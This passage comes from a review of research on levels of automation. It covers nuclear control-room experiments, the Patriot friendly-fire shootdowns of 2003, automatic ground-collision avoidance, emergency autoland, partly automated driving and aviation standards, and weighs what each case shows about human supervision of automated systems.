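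Wickens and colleagues also object that the failure in the experiment was in a valve rather than in the procedure system. They argue that a proper test would have the system become unavailable, recommend a wrong step or leave out something critical. They find it plausible that a more automated aid would help a crew manage a plant fault as long as the aid kept working. The objection is partly right. The procedure system could no longer do its job once it reached the step with the stuck valve, but it never misled anyone, so the experiment cannot show whether crews would have caught bad advice.

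The objection to the measure of situation awareness is stronger. An operator can know which readings matter without knowing their current values. A drone operator, for example, may know that fuel is critical without having noticed that drone 3 is almost out of it. An operator could also answer many of the questions from general knowledge of the plant. The Halden researchers had chosen a questionnaire at the end because stopping a realistic scenario to ask questions can disrupt it. *The Harder They Fall* correctly points out that the 2014 meta-analysis also accepted indirect measures of situation awareness, including whether operators followed wrong advice, but this is a reason to doubt both results.

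Eight crews are also too few to rule out a moderate loss of performance. If each crew is tested in two conditions, eight crews give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' individual differences. If that standard deviation were 30 seconds, the experiment would probably have missed a real average delay of 20 seconds.

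Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the experiment may have been too small in this respect, and added data from two more scenarios in the same series. The differences were still far from significant, with p-values of 0.78 for response time and 0.70 for task performance. They estimated the statistical power of this analysis at 94%. Power is calculated for an effect of a particular size, so the analysis could still have missed a smaller loss, but the new data make a large one less likely.

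Wickens and colleagues' remaining objection is that the operators' ratings deserved more weight because the questions dealt directly with being out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the lumberjack effect does not predict how people feel about automation, and that unfamiliarity or a negative attitude could explain the answers. Both points are reasonable. When licensed operators say that a system leaves them out of the loop, a designer should find out why, but their ratings do not show that they would respond more slowly to a fault.

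Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model has "little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems". One experiment with these limits can't support such a broad claim. The reply gives no evidence that the effect occurs in control rooms, and its authors accept that this is still an open question. The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. Jamieson and Skraaning think that a prediction about complex work needs evidence from complex work before designers rely on it. Defenders of the lumberjack effect can answer that it is a tendency and need not appear in every experiment.

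### Three other nuclear experiments

The 2018 talk also covered three other nuclear experiments. One, at a French simulator in 2002, compared three degrees of procedure automation. Automating procedures made routine work more efficient but did not significantly affect failure performance, situation awareness or workload. This is weak evidence about professional crews because the participants were mostly engineers, worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system. The published statistics also imply there were only six participants.

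In a 2009 experiment at Halden, automation brought a plant from a cold start to 50% power, and the operators helped when something failed. The operators were not used to automation that controlled the whole plant, so the researchers expected them to lose track of what was happening. A search through all the performance data found 17 cases in which the crew had probably lost track and 127 in which it seemed to have kept track. After experts had examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the operators had not lost track as expected. The experiment had no condition with less automation, so it can't show whether the operators would have done better if they had done more of the work themselves.

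The other experiment, from 1998, shows how hard it can be to assign a level of automation to a realistic task. Experts had classified six scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the classification from records of what the plant's automatic devices had done and for how long. The result depended on whether they counted actions or time, and on which devices they included, so they could justify almost any classification.

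### What counts as an automation failure

The argument over the stuck valve led to a broader one about what counts as automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers define the term either too narrowly or too broadly. A narrow definition includes only a breakdown of the automation itself. A very broad one includes anything the automation does that its operator did not expect, which is too inclusive to be of much use in designing an experiment.

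*Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) sorts failures by how they come about. The descriptions below follow its version of the scheme, and the drone examples are invented.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | The automation's own hardware, software or power supply | The route planner crashes |
| Systemic failure | Bad input, a hidden fault elsewhere, or a conflict with other automation | A faulty fuel sensor leads the planner to send a drone too far |
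| Interaction breakdown | The design hides what the automation is doing, or misleads the operator | The planner changes mode without showing it |
| Human or organisational slip | Poor training, overload or a mistake in setting up the automation | A tired operator enters the wrong search area |

Skraaning uses the Boeing 737 MAX accidents to explain systemic failure. The automation worked as its designers intended, but became uncontrollable when it received unreliable input. The narrow definition would not count this as an automation failure, though pilots probably would.

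Which experiments count as tests depends on how "automation failure" is defined. The Halden crews never faced one if the term covers only a breakdown of the procedure system, but they faced one in every scenario if it also covers a plant fault that stops the automation. If researchers leave the definition open, they could dismiss any unwelcome result by saying that the wrong thing had failed. They can avoid this by stating before an experiment which failures their prediction covers.

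The kind of failure may also affect how hard it is to recover. When a route planner crashes, the operator knows at once to take over. When a fuel sensor is wrong, the planner still looks normal, so the operator has to notice the problem and work out which reading to believe. A loss of skill would matter in both cases, but complacency would be harmful mainly in the second. An experimenter who only switches automation off could therefore miss much of the danger.

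Failures in laboratory experiments are also usually arbitrary. In the space-capsule experiment, for example, students had no way to predict when the aid would be wrong. Professionals can often learn when a system is unreliable, such as in icing or heavy traffic, and watch it more closely then. Experiments with arbitrary failures may therefore overstate how often experienced operators miss a failure, but they may also understate it, because failures in working systems are rarer.

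Kanaan and Donmez sorted failures from research on automated driving into these types and found only two experiments with systemic failures. In most of the others, the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode. Nobody has yet shown that people respond differently to each type, so the scheme is only a guide to what researchers should test.

Some researchers doubt that human factors specialists should focus on classifying failures. Mumaw argues in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) that they should mainly specify how a display shows what automation is doing, both when it fails and when it works as designed but leads to an unsafe event. Such specifications would help a designer improve a particular cockpit, but a researcher testing the lumberjack effect still has to choose which failure to simulate.

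Halden has begun experiments on systemic failures. IFE (2023), the Norwegian institute that runs the laboratory, listed a report on operators' responses to these failures in the programme for a meeting that September. According to Skraaning, operators work individually at a simulator of a small modular reactor, and in one kind of scenario the automation continues toward its goals without detecting that something in the plant has failed. Testing operators individually makes it easier to test enough of them, but removes the colleagues who might have caught an error.

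### When the procedure system is wrong

Other work at Halden comes closer to the test that Wickens and colleagues asked for. Bye (2020), in *Experiments performed in Halden simulators, the link between technology and crew roles*, reports experiments in which a computerised procedure system wrongly evaluated the state of the plant. The system marked each step with a green tick if it evaluated the requirement as met and a red cross if it evaluated it as not met.

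Participants at a training centre, who were not licensed operators, noticed when the system showed a cross for a requirement that the plant had met, but not when it showed a tick for one that the plant had not met. This makes sense because a false cross interrupts the work and prompts someone to investigate, while a false tick, which is usually the more dangerous error, lets everyone carry on.

In a follow-up at a power plant's training simulator, the crew checked everything and did not show this weakness. The plant's operating rules required this checking, and the crew had trained for it. This suggests that training and working rules can protect people from automation bias without changes to the automation's design. Early exposure to a wrong diagnosis had a similar benefit in the second capsule experiment.

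However, Bye asks how such thorough checking affects workload, and cites research in which computerised procedures increased the load on shift supervisors, partly because they had to give so many confirmations. A crew that confirms every step may have little time to spare when several things go wrong at once. The experiments also didn't compare degrees of automation, so they show that trained crews can resist a misleading aid, but not whether this becomes harder as the aid does more.

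### Controllers and helicopter pilots

Outside nuclear power, the best-known test with professionals is Metzger and Parasuraman's (2005) experiment with 20 experienced air traffic controllers, in which a tool that predicted conflicts between aircraft missed one. When the tool worked, the controllers performed significantly better with it than without it (p = 0.01). When it missed the conflict, they tended to do worse than controllers working manually, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.14). The scenario with the failure always came last, when practice should have made the controllers better at the task.

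The pattern matches the lumberjack effect, and controllers with the tool looked at the radar less often, which supports that interpretation. But the experiment compared an information aid with no aid, so it does not show that controllers would do even worse if the tool also chose the solution.

In their table of experiments with professionals, Jamieson and Skraaning score this experiment zero for both routine performance and performance after a failure. The zero for performance after a failure follows from their method, which treats every non-significant difference as a tie. But the experiment found a significant benefit when the tool worked, which is hard to reconcile with a zero for routine performance.

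Several small experiments that find no effect are weak evidence that no effect exists. If automation does slow recovery and each experiment has a 30% chance of detecting this, three experiments would all miss it about 34% of the time ($0.7^3 \approx 0.34$). To show that professionals are unaffected, researchers would need larger samples or estimates precise enough to rule out a meaningful slowdown.

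Military helicopter pilots have tested automation closer to the drone examples. In *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications*, Roth and Schulte (2022) had ten pilots, who averaged 2,486 flight hours, manage three drones from a helicopter simulator. During each 10- to 15-minute mission, ground units asked to borrow a drone, and the pilot had to fit the request into the plan.

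In the manual condition, pilots did this unaided. In the second, a planning agent offered a range of workable solutions without rating them. In the third, it proposed the best one, which pilots could accept or change. The agent carried out a solution only after the pilot confirmed it, so the third condition was a form of management by consent. The simulation froze once per mission while pilots marked on a blank map where they thought the drones were.

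| Measure | Manual | Range of solutions | One proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to deal with a request | 25.2 seconds | 17.9 seconds | 16.7 seconds |
| Workload, self-rated from 0 to 6 | 2.05 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| Average error in placing the drones on the map | 1.91 | 1.86 | 2.39 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, so they are only suggestive. Offering several solutions saved about 85% as much time as offering a single proposal, without any sign that pilots lost track of the drones. Roth and Schulte suggest that choosing a solution helped pilots remember it, the same argument the National Research Council panel had made in 1998. But comparing solutions took effort, and pilots rated their workload highest in that condition, so a pilot handling many requests might prefer a single proposal.

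By design, the agent never made a planning error in this experiment, so the results apply only to routine work. If the awareness scores reflect a real difference, poorer recovery from a bad plan would be more likely, but nobody tested this.

Evidence from rail signalling is more favourable to automation. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, cites work on signalling by Balfe, Sharples and Wilson among the research in which automation delivered intended benefits such as lower workload.

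### Consent and exception in a nuclear emergency

Watkins and colleagues also directly compared management by consent with management by exception, which few experiments have done. Each participant worked through a simplified emergency procedure for a plant that had lost all alternating-current power, with two members of the research team playing the rest of the crew. The automation helped with all 25 steps and was wrong at two of them. Participants had to approve or override each step under management by consent, while under management by exception the procedure moved on unless they intervened in time.

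Participants responded faster under exception, averaging 7.3 seconds compared with 8.8 under consent. They also felt more time pressure, rating it 28 out of 100 compared with 19. Other measures, including brain activity and heart-rate variability, indicated a higher workload under exception. The researchers had expected the opposite, and suggest that participants had to watch the automation more closely when it could proceed without them.

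This complicates the case for management by exception as a remedy for overload. A deadline for a veto saves the operator a click but gives them something else to monitor. However, the ratings were low in both conditions, so the experiment did not test what happens when there are more decisions than an operator can review. It also measured performance only as response time, so it can't show whether people caught more of the automation's two errors under one arrangement than the other. A difference in errors caught would be the best reason to prefer one arrangement.

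The 45 participants were students who had never run a plant. In earlier research at the same facility, novices and former operators reported similar workloads on simple tasks, such as checking a reading or opening a valve. That makes the workload results more credible, but it provides little evidence of how a licensed crew would handle an unfamiliar fault.

Other nuclear experiments that Watkins and colleagues review had conflicting results. Jou and others found that automation reduced workload during a reactor shutdown but not when operators reset alarms. Qing and others found that more automated procedures reduced workload compared with paper ones but also reduced situation awareness, the reverse of the Halden result. Skraaning, Eitrheim and Lau found that a display showing what the automation was doing improved operators' awareness and trust but made them worse at detecting disturbances,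 perhaps because it gave them too much to watch.

The most recent experiment gives some support to management by consent. In *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared several degrees of automation on a simulated task of controlling a steam generator. The two best overall were "consensual operation" and the next degree up, high automation. A designer could therefore cite the result in favour of either keeping the operator's approval or automating further. To choose between them, the designer would need to know how each version performs when the automation is wrong.

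## Evidence from systems in use

Even the most realistic simulator experiments last only a few hours, and participants know that nobody will get hurt. Systems in service show how people behave after years of working with automation, when a mistake can kill. But investigators cannot rerun a battle or an accident with a different level of automation, so the strength of each case as evidence depends on how confidently they can work out what would otherwise have happened.

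The table covers four systems with a public record. The levels are approximate because the ten-level scale describes single decisions, and some of these systems act continuously.

| System | What it automates | Level | What the person is supposed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot air defence, semi-automatic mode | Detecting, classifying and engaging targets | 5 | Authorise each engagement |
| Patriot air defence, automatic mode | Detecting, classifying and engaging targets | 6 | Stop any engagement that is wrong |
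| Automatic ground-collision avoidance | Predicting a crash and pulling up | 6 or 7 | Fly the aircraft, and override the system if necessary |
| Emergency landing system | Flying to an airport and landing | 7 | Take back control if able and willing |
| Partly automated driving | Steering and speed | About 7 | Watch the road and take over at any moment |

### Patriot's two modes

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down ballistic missiles and aircraft. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on it for much of his career. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, which amounts to management by consent, and an automatic mode, which amounts to management by exception. In both modes, the software has already detected and classified the object.

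Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system meant to stop the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, where the sky is more crowded and it is easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the Gulf War of 1991, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to work through each step of an engagement. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but the Army came out of it very confident in the automatic mode.

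In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Patriot units also shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three people.

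### The Tornado

On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. According to the inquiry summary in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen showing an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification signal, to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, and got no answer. They were following their rules of engagement when they fired.

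The Tornado had not replied because its identification equipment had a fault its crew did not know about. The Patriot software also counted a missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile. The Patriot crew's check therefore relied on some of the same evidence as the software's classification and could not expose the mistake. Even a careful reviewer may add little when given only the evidence the machine used.

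The crew lacked a wider view of the airspace because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought better information would probably have led them to recognise the aircraft as friendly.

Published accounts leave Patriot's level of automation uncertain. The Ministry of Defence states that the crew launched the missile, which suggests management by consent, but the Defense Science Board describes the system's operating procedure as "largely automatic", which suggests management by exception. Whichever it was, the case is poor evidence that one is safer than the other.

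The accounts also disagree about how long the crew had to decide. According to the Ministry of Defence, they had about one minute, and waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds. A person could have contributed usefully in a minute, but a ten-second limit brings the case close to the exception that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens allowed for decisions that leave a person no time to respond.

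### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before it fired again. They kept batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby, so that none could fire until somebody made it ready. In effect, this added a consent step to a mode designed to fire unless an operator intervened.

Hawley (2017) describes how this failed. Radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's engagements ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only for them to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for a target and found a US Navy F/A-18, which the missile destroyed.

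The officer had unknowingly authorised the shot. The same order meant "prepare" in semi-automatic mode and "fire" in automatic mode, and the officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight, but Hawley argued that the board was judging with hindsight and that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

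Both shootdowns also show a weakness in sorting decisions by risk. Giving a machine more authority over incoming missiles than over aircraft makes sense, since missiles leave less time and are never friendly. But the software's own classification determined which rule applied, so once it had labelled an aircraft as a missile, the aircraft lost the protection of the stricter rule.

The first error in each case was therefore in the automation of information. Under the 2000 model, information should be highly automated only if designers can show that the automation is reliable, and Patriot did not meet that condition. Hawley reports that the Army's own operational tests had shown the software sometimes misclassified objects. Software upgrades did not fully solve the problem, and operators did not learn about it in training.

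### How often Patriot was wrong

Hawley gives the friendly-fire rate as 18%, or two of the 11 engagements by US units. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft per 20,000 sorties. Friendly fire could be rare per sortie yet a large share of engagements because, as with alarms for rare hazards, there were few real threats. Friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

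The share of Patriot engagements involving friendly aircraft depended as much on the number of missiles Iraq fired as on the software. If Iraq had fired ten times as many and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, friendly aircraft would have been only about 2% of its engagements. The Defense Science Board accepted that a heavy missile attack would need a largely automatic procedure, but criticized this procedure as poorly suited to the conditions of 2003.

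The 18% figure is also very imprecise because there were so few engagements. Treating the engagements as independent trials gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52%.

The figures also do not show how many people a stricter procedure would have saved. Suppose requiring consent for every shot would have prevented both shootdowns but let one of the nine ballistic missiles through. Whether that would have been better depends on where the missile would have landed and what it carried, and the coalition feared chemical warheads.

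After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. Patriot units did not fire again during the campaign, but no more ballistic missiles came, so the campaign did not show whether approval would have arrived in time. Hawley thinks it often could not have.

### What investigators recommended

The Defense Science Board identified three main shortfalls. The system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries, surveillance aircraft and ships did not share enough information to form a common picture. Finally, Patriot's operators had learned to trust software that left them too little control. To address the last problem, the board recommended more operator involvement, with changes to software, displays and training.

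This is official support for a lower level of automation, but the level was one of many factors. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the Tornado's route and its faulty identification equipment. It concluded that a working reply from the Tornado would have prevented the shootdown, with no change to the operators' role.

Hawley traces the problem to what he calls "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate functions without considering the effect on the people who remain. Nobody had worked out exactly which tasks were left for Patriot's operators, or whether they could perform them. An Army board criticised the training as "rote drills" that did little to develop judgment. The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions.

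Some of the skill loss came from the choice of training rather than from automation itself. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied".

Hawley is well informed but not neutral, because he had warned the Army about the risks of automated air defence in a 1992 paper and the Army did not act on it. A warning given 11 years in advance is better evidence than an explanation devised afterwards. However, people also warn about systems that never fail, and those warnings attract no attention later.

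The Army came closest to a second trial in 2005 and 2006, when it tested new Patriot software together with a larger command post that gave more people a view of each engagement. Friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still too frequent. The test showed that adding people to a decision is not enough if they lack the skill to question the machine. Because the crews had not reached their training objectives beforehand, it did not show that greater human control is useless. In 2017, Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

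By then, Hawley doubted that better training could fully solve the problem. People are poor at watching for rare events, and he considered it unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He placed current systems on a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and automation that needs no supervisor. This is a problem for the case for intermediate levels, since a person who shares decisions with the machine still has to notice when it is wrong. Yet Hawley did not want to abandon high automation, because he thought operators who insisted on checking too much could be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles.

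### Fighters that pull up by themselves

Automatic ground-collision avoidance also acts without waiting for approval, but its record is much better. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity if a crash is imminent. The pilot can override it.

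A pilot who loses consciousness in a hard turn is incapacitated for an average of 12 seconds, followed by 15 seconds of recovery, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). A student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness in an F-16 during a high-speed manoeuvre. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (AGCAS) began recovering the aircraft, and the student woke up in time to help complete the recovery.

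Disorientation is a less obvious case for automatic action, because the pilot is awake and believes the aircraft is flying normally. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes an F-22 pilot in 2020 who was flying through cloud and concentrating on a display. The aircraft rolled partly upside down and began to dive. The system took over at 13,520 feet, when the aircraft was travelling at about 600 miles per hour, and completed the recovery about 2,600 feet above the ground.

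Two other F-22 incidents show how much the time available matters. In March 2021, a pilot who was looking for another aircraft during combat practice flew into a steep dive over the Pacific. When the system took control, the F-22 was at 4,520 feet, with its nose 42 degrees down and a speed of about 800 miles per hour. If it was moving in the direction its nose pointed, it was losing height at about

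$$1{,}173 \times \sin 42^\circ \approx 785 \text{ feet per second}$$

and would have hit the water in less than six seconds. Even with an automatic recovery, the aircraft came within 1,730 feet of the water. At the same rate of descent, a pilot who started an identical recovery just over two seconds later would have crashed.

In December 2016, another disoriented pilot was descending over the Gulf of Mexico at 9,400 feet per minute. The system sounded an alert at 1,540 feet, about ten seconds before the aircraft would have hit the water, and this warning was enough for the pilot to level off at 1,430 feet. The same kind of danger can therefore call for level 4 when a conscious pilot has ten seconds, and for automatic action when there are only two seconds to spare.

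### Counting the saves

*Software Saves Lives* (Cremedas, 2022) reports the Air Force Safety Center's count of 11 F-16s, three F-22s and 15 people saved. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. In 2022, the Air Force also reported 12 F-16s saved, along with the three F-22s.

The number of F-22 saves depends on what qualifies as a save. The Safety Center counts all three incidents, while Lockheed Martin counts only the one in Alaska, citing an internal Department of Defense analysis. In the 2016 incident the pilot made the recovery, so it is evidence for a good warning rather than for automatic control.

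A save is also stronger evidence that the system prevented a crash when the system acts later. The system in the F-16 and F-35 adapts to the terrain below and acts at the last moment. The F-22's system uses a minimum altitude that the pilot sets beforehand, so it can intervene while the pilot might still have time to recover.

The record is stronger evidence than most cases without a comparison group, because investigators can use physics to work out what would have happened to an unconscious pilot in a steep dive without intervention. By contrast, to judge whether a Patriot crew working at a lower level of automation would have spared the Tornado, they have to guess what several people would have thought and done.

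A list of saves omits crashes that the system failed to prevent and any harm it caused by pulling up at the wrong time. It also does not show whether pilots take more risks because they expect the system to rescue them. Cremedas mentions researchers who wanted further study of how pilots might misuse the system or refuse to use it.

A fairer test would compare crashes per flying hour in aircraft with and without the system. This should be possible, because only about two-thirds of Air Force F-16s had it when *Popular Science* reported on the incidents. The comparison would have to allow for differences in the aircraft's age and missions. Without such a comparison, claims about the system's overall benefit remain forecasts. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that ground collisions cause 75% of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98% of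 them. If both figures are right, the system would prevent about 74% of all F-16 deaths.

The US Navy's Super Hornets offer a rough comparison with a lower level of automation. They have a system that warns the pilot of an approaching collision and advises how to avoid it. The Navy is preparing to add automatic recovery, and stated in its 2026 budget request that this could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades. This suggests that warnings alone were not enough, although the claim covers a long period and the Navy was making a case for funding.

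The Navy has combined the two approaches for older Hornets. NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) describes a system that gives visual and spoken warnings first and takes control only if the pilot does not respond. Test pilots flew 64 flights between 2023 and 2025, including 16 to check that it would not give false warnings or pull up unnecessarily. The Navy planned to start introducing it in early 2026.

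Pilots have become more willing to accept such systems. Mark Ruddell, an engineer at the Safety Center, told Cremedas that pilots had once objected to a computer flying their aircraft but now asked when they would get the system. Ruddell had argued for the system at safety meetings, so his account is not independent evidence. The change is still notable because Itoh, Inagaki and Moray had found that trust declined when automation was imperfect.

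Collision avoidance and Patriot's automatic mode have similar levels of automation but make very different decisions. A fighter's computer predicts the aircraft's path relative to the ground from things it can measure well. Patriot's software has to infer what an object is and whose side it is on, sometimes from a missing radio reply. A pilot who does nothing moments before a crash is probably unable to respond, whereas an operator who does not stop a Patriot launch may simply trust that the display is correct. Errors are also more serious with Patriot, because an unnecessary launch can kill a friendly crew, while an unnecessary pull-up can spoil a manoeuvre.

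### A landing that the pilots left to the machine

Some light aircraft can now land themselves in an emergency. AIN's *emergency autoland reshapes light aircraft market* (2026) reports the first use of such a system in a real emergency, aboard a twin-engine turboprop near Denver. The system switched itself on when cabin pressure became too low, which can make pilots lose consciousness.

The two pilots had put on oxygen masks and remained conscious. They could have taken over, but they were in cloud, over mountains, with ice forming on the aircraft. They decided to let the system continue, and it landed safely.

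Management by exception worked here as its supporters would hope. The machine acted at once, in case nobody could respond, and the pilots then had time to consider whether to stop it. They were able to intervene and chose not to. The case shows that high automation can leave people a real choice when they have time to make it and an alternative that they understand. But one successful landing does not show that the system was safer than the pilots, who might also have landed without trouble.

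### Drivers who have to keep watching

Drivers of partly automated cars have a harder job, because they have to supervise continuously. The car industry calls this kind of automation "level 2", on a separate scale from 0 to 5 that describes how much of the driving a car can do. On the 1978 scale, it is closer to level 7, because the car makes each adjustment without needing the driver's approval.

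Unlike the Patriot and collision-avoidance records, research on partly automated cars usually includes a comparison condition. Vasta and Biondi combined 41 studies, which had 1,482 participants in total. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads and 22 in simulators. All of them compared partly automated driving with manual driving, and most had the same people do both.

Mental workload did not differ significantly between driving with the automation on and with it off. But drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things, such as using a phone, when it was on. This does not quite fit the usual prediction that automation lowers workload and leaves the person with too little to do.

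The results behind this average conflict. Stapel and colleagues found that drivers reported a lower workload with the automation on, while Kim and colleagues found a higher one, which they attributed to the effort of supervising the car for a long time. Researchers also measured workload in different ways, including questionnaires, heart rate, brain activity and reaction times, and these measures often disagree. The lack of a significant average difference does not prove that supervising a car is as demanding as driving it.

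The results on attention are more directly relevant to the argument for intermediate levels. The same reduction in work can be useful in one job and dangerous in another. In a drone control station, a designer may want automation to free the operator's attention for other drones. A driver has only one car to control and may use the freed attention to look at a phone.

Looking away more often does not necessarily make driving more dangerous overall. Suppose a manual driver looks away 15% of the time and meets 1,000 hazards, so 150 arise while the driver is not watching. With automation, the driver looks away 30% of the time, but the car handles 900 of the hazards itself. Of the remaining 100, 30 arise while the driver is not watching. With these invented figures, automation is better by this measure as long as the car handles more than half of the hazards.

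The calculation assumes that the hazards left for the driver are no harder to handle than the rest. This is unlikely, since they are the ones the car could not handle. A driver who has been looking at a phone may also need longer to understand what is happening. Vasta and Biondi excluded studies that covered only how drivers take over, so their results do not show how much extra time drivers need.

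They also cite preliminary crash data from US safety agencies suggesting that drivers using these systems disengage from driving more often than manual drivers do. Crash data measure real consequences, which gaze studies cannot. But a useful comparison of crash rates has to cover the same types of road, because drivers can use partial automation only in some conditions. If they use it mainly on motorways, comparing its crash rate with the rate for all manual driving would make it look safer than it is.

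## The dispute over whether levels are a sound basis for design

Engineers and regulators have built many scales of automation since 1978, of which the levels of driving automation are the best known. Critics object that a level leaves out most of what a designer needs to know and that predictions based on levels are too weak to use. Defenders mostly reply that levels are one useful tool among several.

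### Levels in standards and regulations

The US Federal Aviation Administration included the ten levels in its *Human Factors Design Standard*, a reference for people who design systems for the agency. In the 2003 edition, the FAA adopted, almost word for word, the National Research Council panel's limit on automating risky decisions. The FAA's version omits the panel's conditions for going beyond a suggestion, and it is a recommendation rather than a requirement.

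Levels take up only about two of the automation chapter's 33 pages. Most of the rest covers topics such as feedback, displays, training and failures. One neighbouring rule seems to discourage partial automation, but it is about habitual actions and need not apply to decisions. Under this rule, designers should automate a well-practised sequence of actions completely or leave all of it to the person, because automating part of it brings no benefit and may make performance worse.

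SAE International, the engineering body behind the driving levels, moved further from the original with a scale that covers the whole job of driving instead of a single decision. Kaliardos (2022), an FAA specialist, explains in *Enough Fluff* that SAE built the levels from five variables: speed control, steering, responding to events, taking over when something goes wrong, and the conditions in which the system can work. At level 1 the car controls speed or steering, and at level 2 it controls both. From level 3 it also watches the road. A level 3 car relies on the driver to take over when asked, while a level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop if nobody responds. Levels 3 and 4 differ in what happens when the person does nothing, much as management by consent differs from management by exception.

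Some automated systems have no SAE level. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the 2016 version of the scale excluded automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both intervene in driving. The scale therefore omits emergency braking, one of Inagaki and Sheridan's main examples of a machine that may need authority over a person.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) stayed closer to the 2000 model. In guidance published in March 2024, it sorts AI systems into six classes by combining the model's four functions with the authority the person keeps.

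| Class | What the AI system does | Authority of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the person decide | Full |
| 2A | Carries out actions, and may make decisions that the person can check and override | Full |
| 2B | Makes some decisions itself and shares out tasks with the person as the work proceeds | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person who can override it for safety after an alert | Limited |
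| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | None |

The purpose has also changed, because a manufacturer uses the class to work out which safety objectives its system has to meet. The class therefore follows from the design instead of guiding it. A system takes the class of its most automated function, and an applicant in doubt must assume the higher class. The class stays the same throughout a flight, even if the pilot switches to a less automated mode.

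This can hide the distinction between consent and exception. EASA puts a system in class 2A when the person decides and the system carries out the choice. The class also includes a system that decides to continue a landing while the pilot is free to override it, which is closer to management by exception. A drone replanner could move from consent to exception and stay in class 2A, provided the operator could still check every decision and intervene.

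### What person and machine need from each other

Researchers debated the value of levels in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. David Kaber, who had developed a ten-level scale with Mica Endsley, wrote the lead article, and other specialists replied to it. Kaber accepted many of the criticisms but wanted to keep levels and describe the effects of each one in more detail.

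Among them were Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich, who object that levels describe what the machine does and leave out the joint work. They propose that designers start from how the person and the machine depend on each other, and check that a design has these properties:

- *observability*: each can detect what the other is doing and how the work stands
- *predictability*: each can anticipate what the other will do next
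- *directability*: each can influence what the other does

Their example is planning footsteps for a humanoid robot. Software can quickly calculate steps across rubble, but a person looking at the camera picture may be better at noticing that a block will tip. If the screen shows the planned steps before the robot moves, the operator knows where each foot will land. If the operator can also move one step to firmer ground and leave the rest to the software, the path may be better than a manual or an automatic one. A designer who asked only whether to automate footstep planning could easily miss this arrangement.

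Their method, interdependence analysis, divides the work into small tasks. For each task, the designer asks who could do it, how reliably, and how the other party could help. The table uses invented entries to apply a simplified version to the drone approaching a missile site.

| Task | Software | Operator | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the missile site | Usually succeeds | Can add a site reported by radio | A way to mark threats by hand |
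| Find routes that the fuel allows | Succeeds quickly | Can do it slowly | A display of the fuel left on each route |
| Judge whether the detour is worth it | Lacks the knowledge | Can do it with the right information | A forecast of which search areas the drone would miss |
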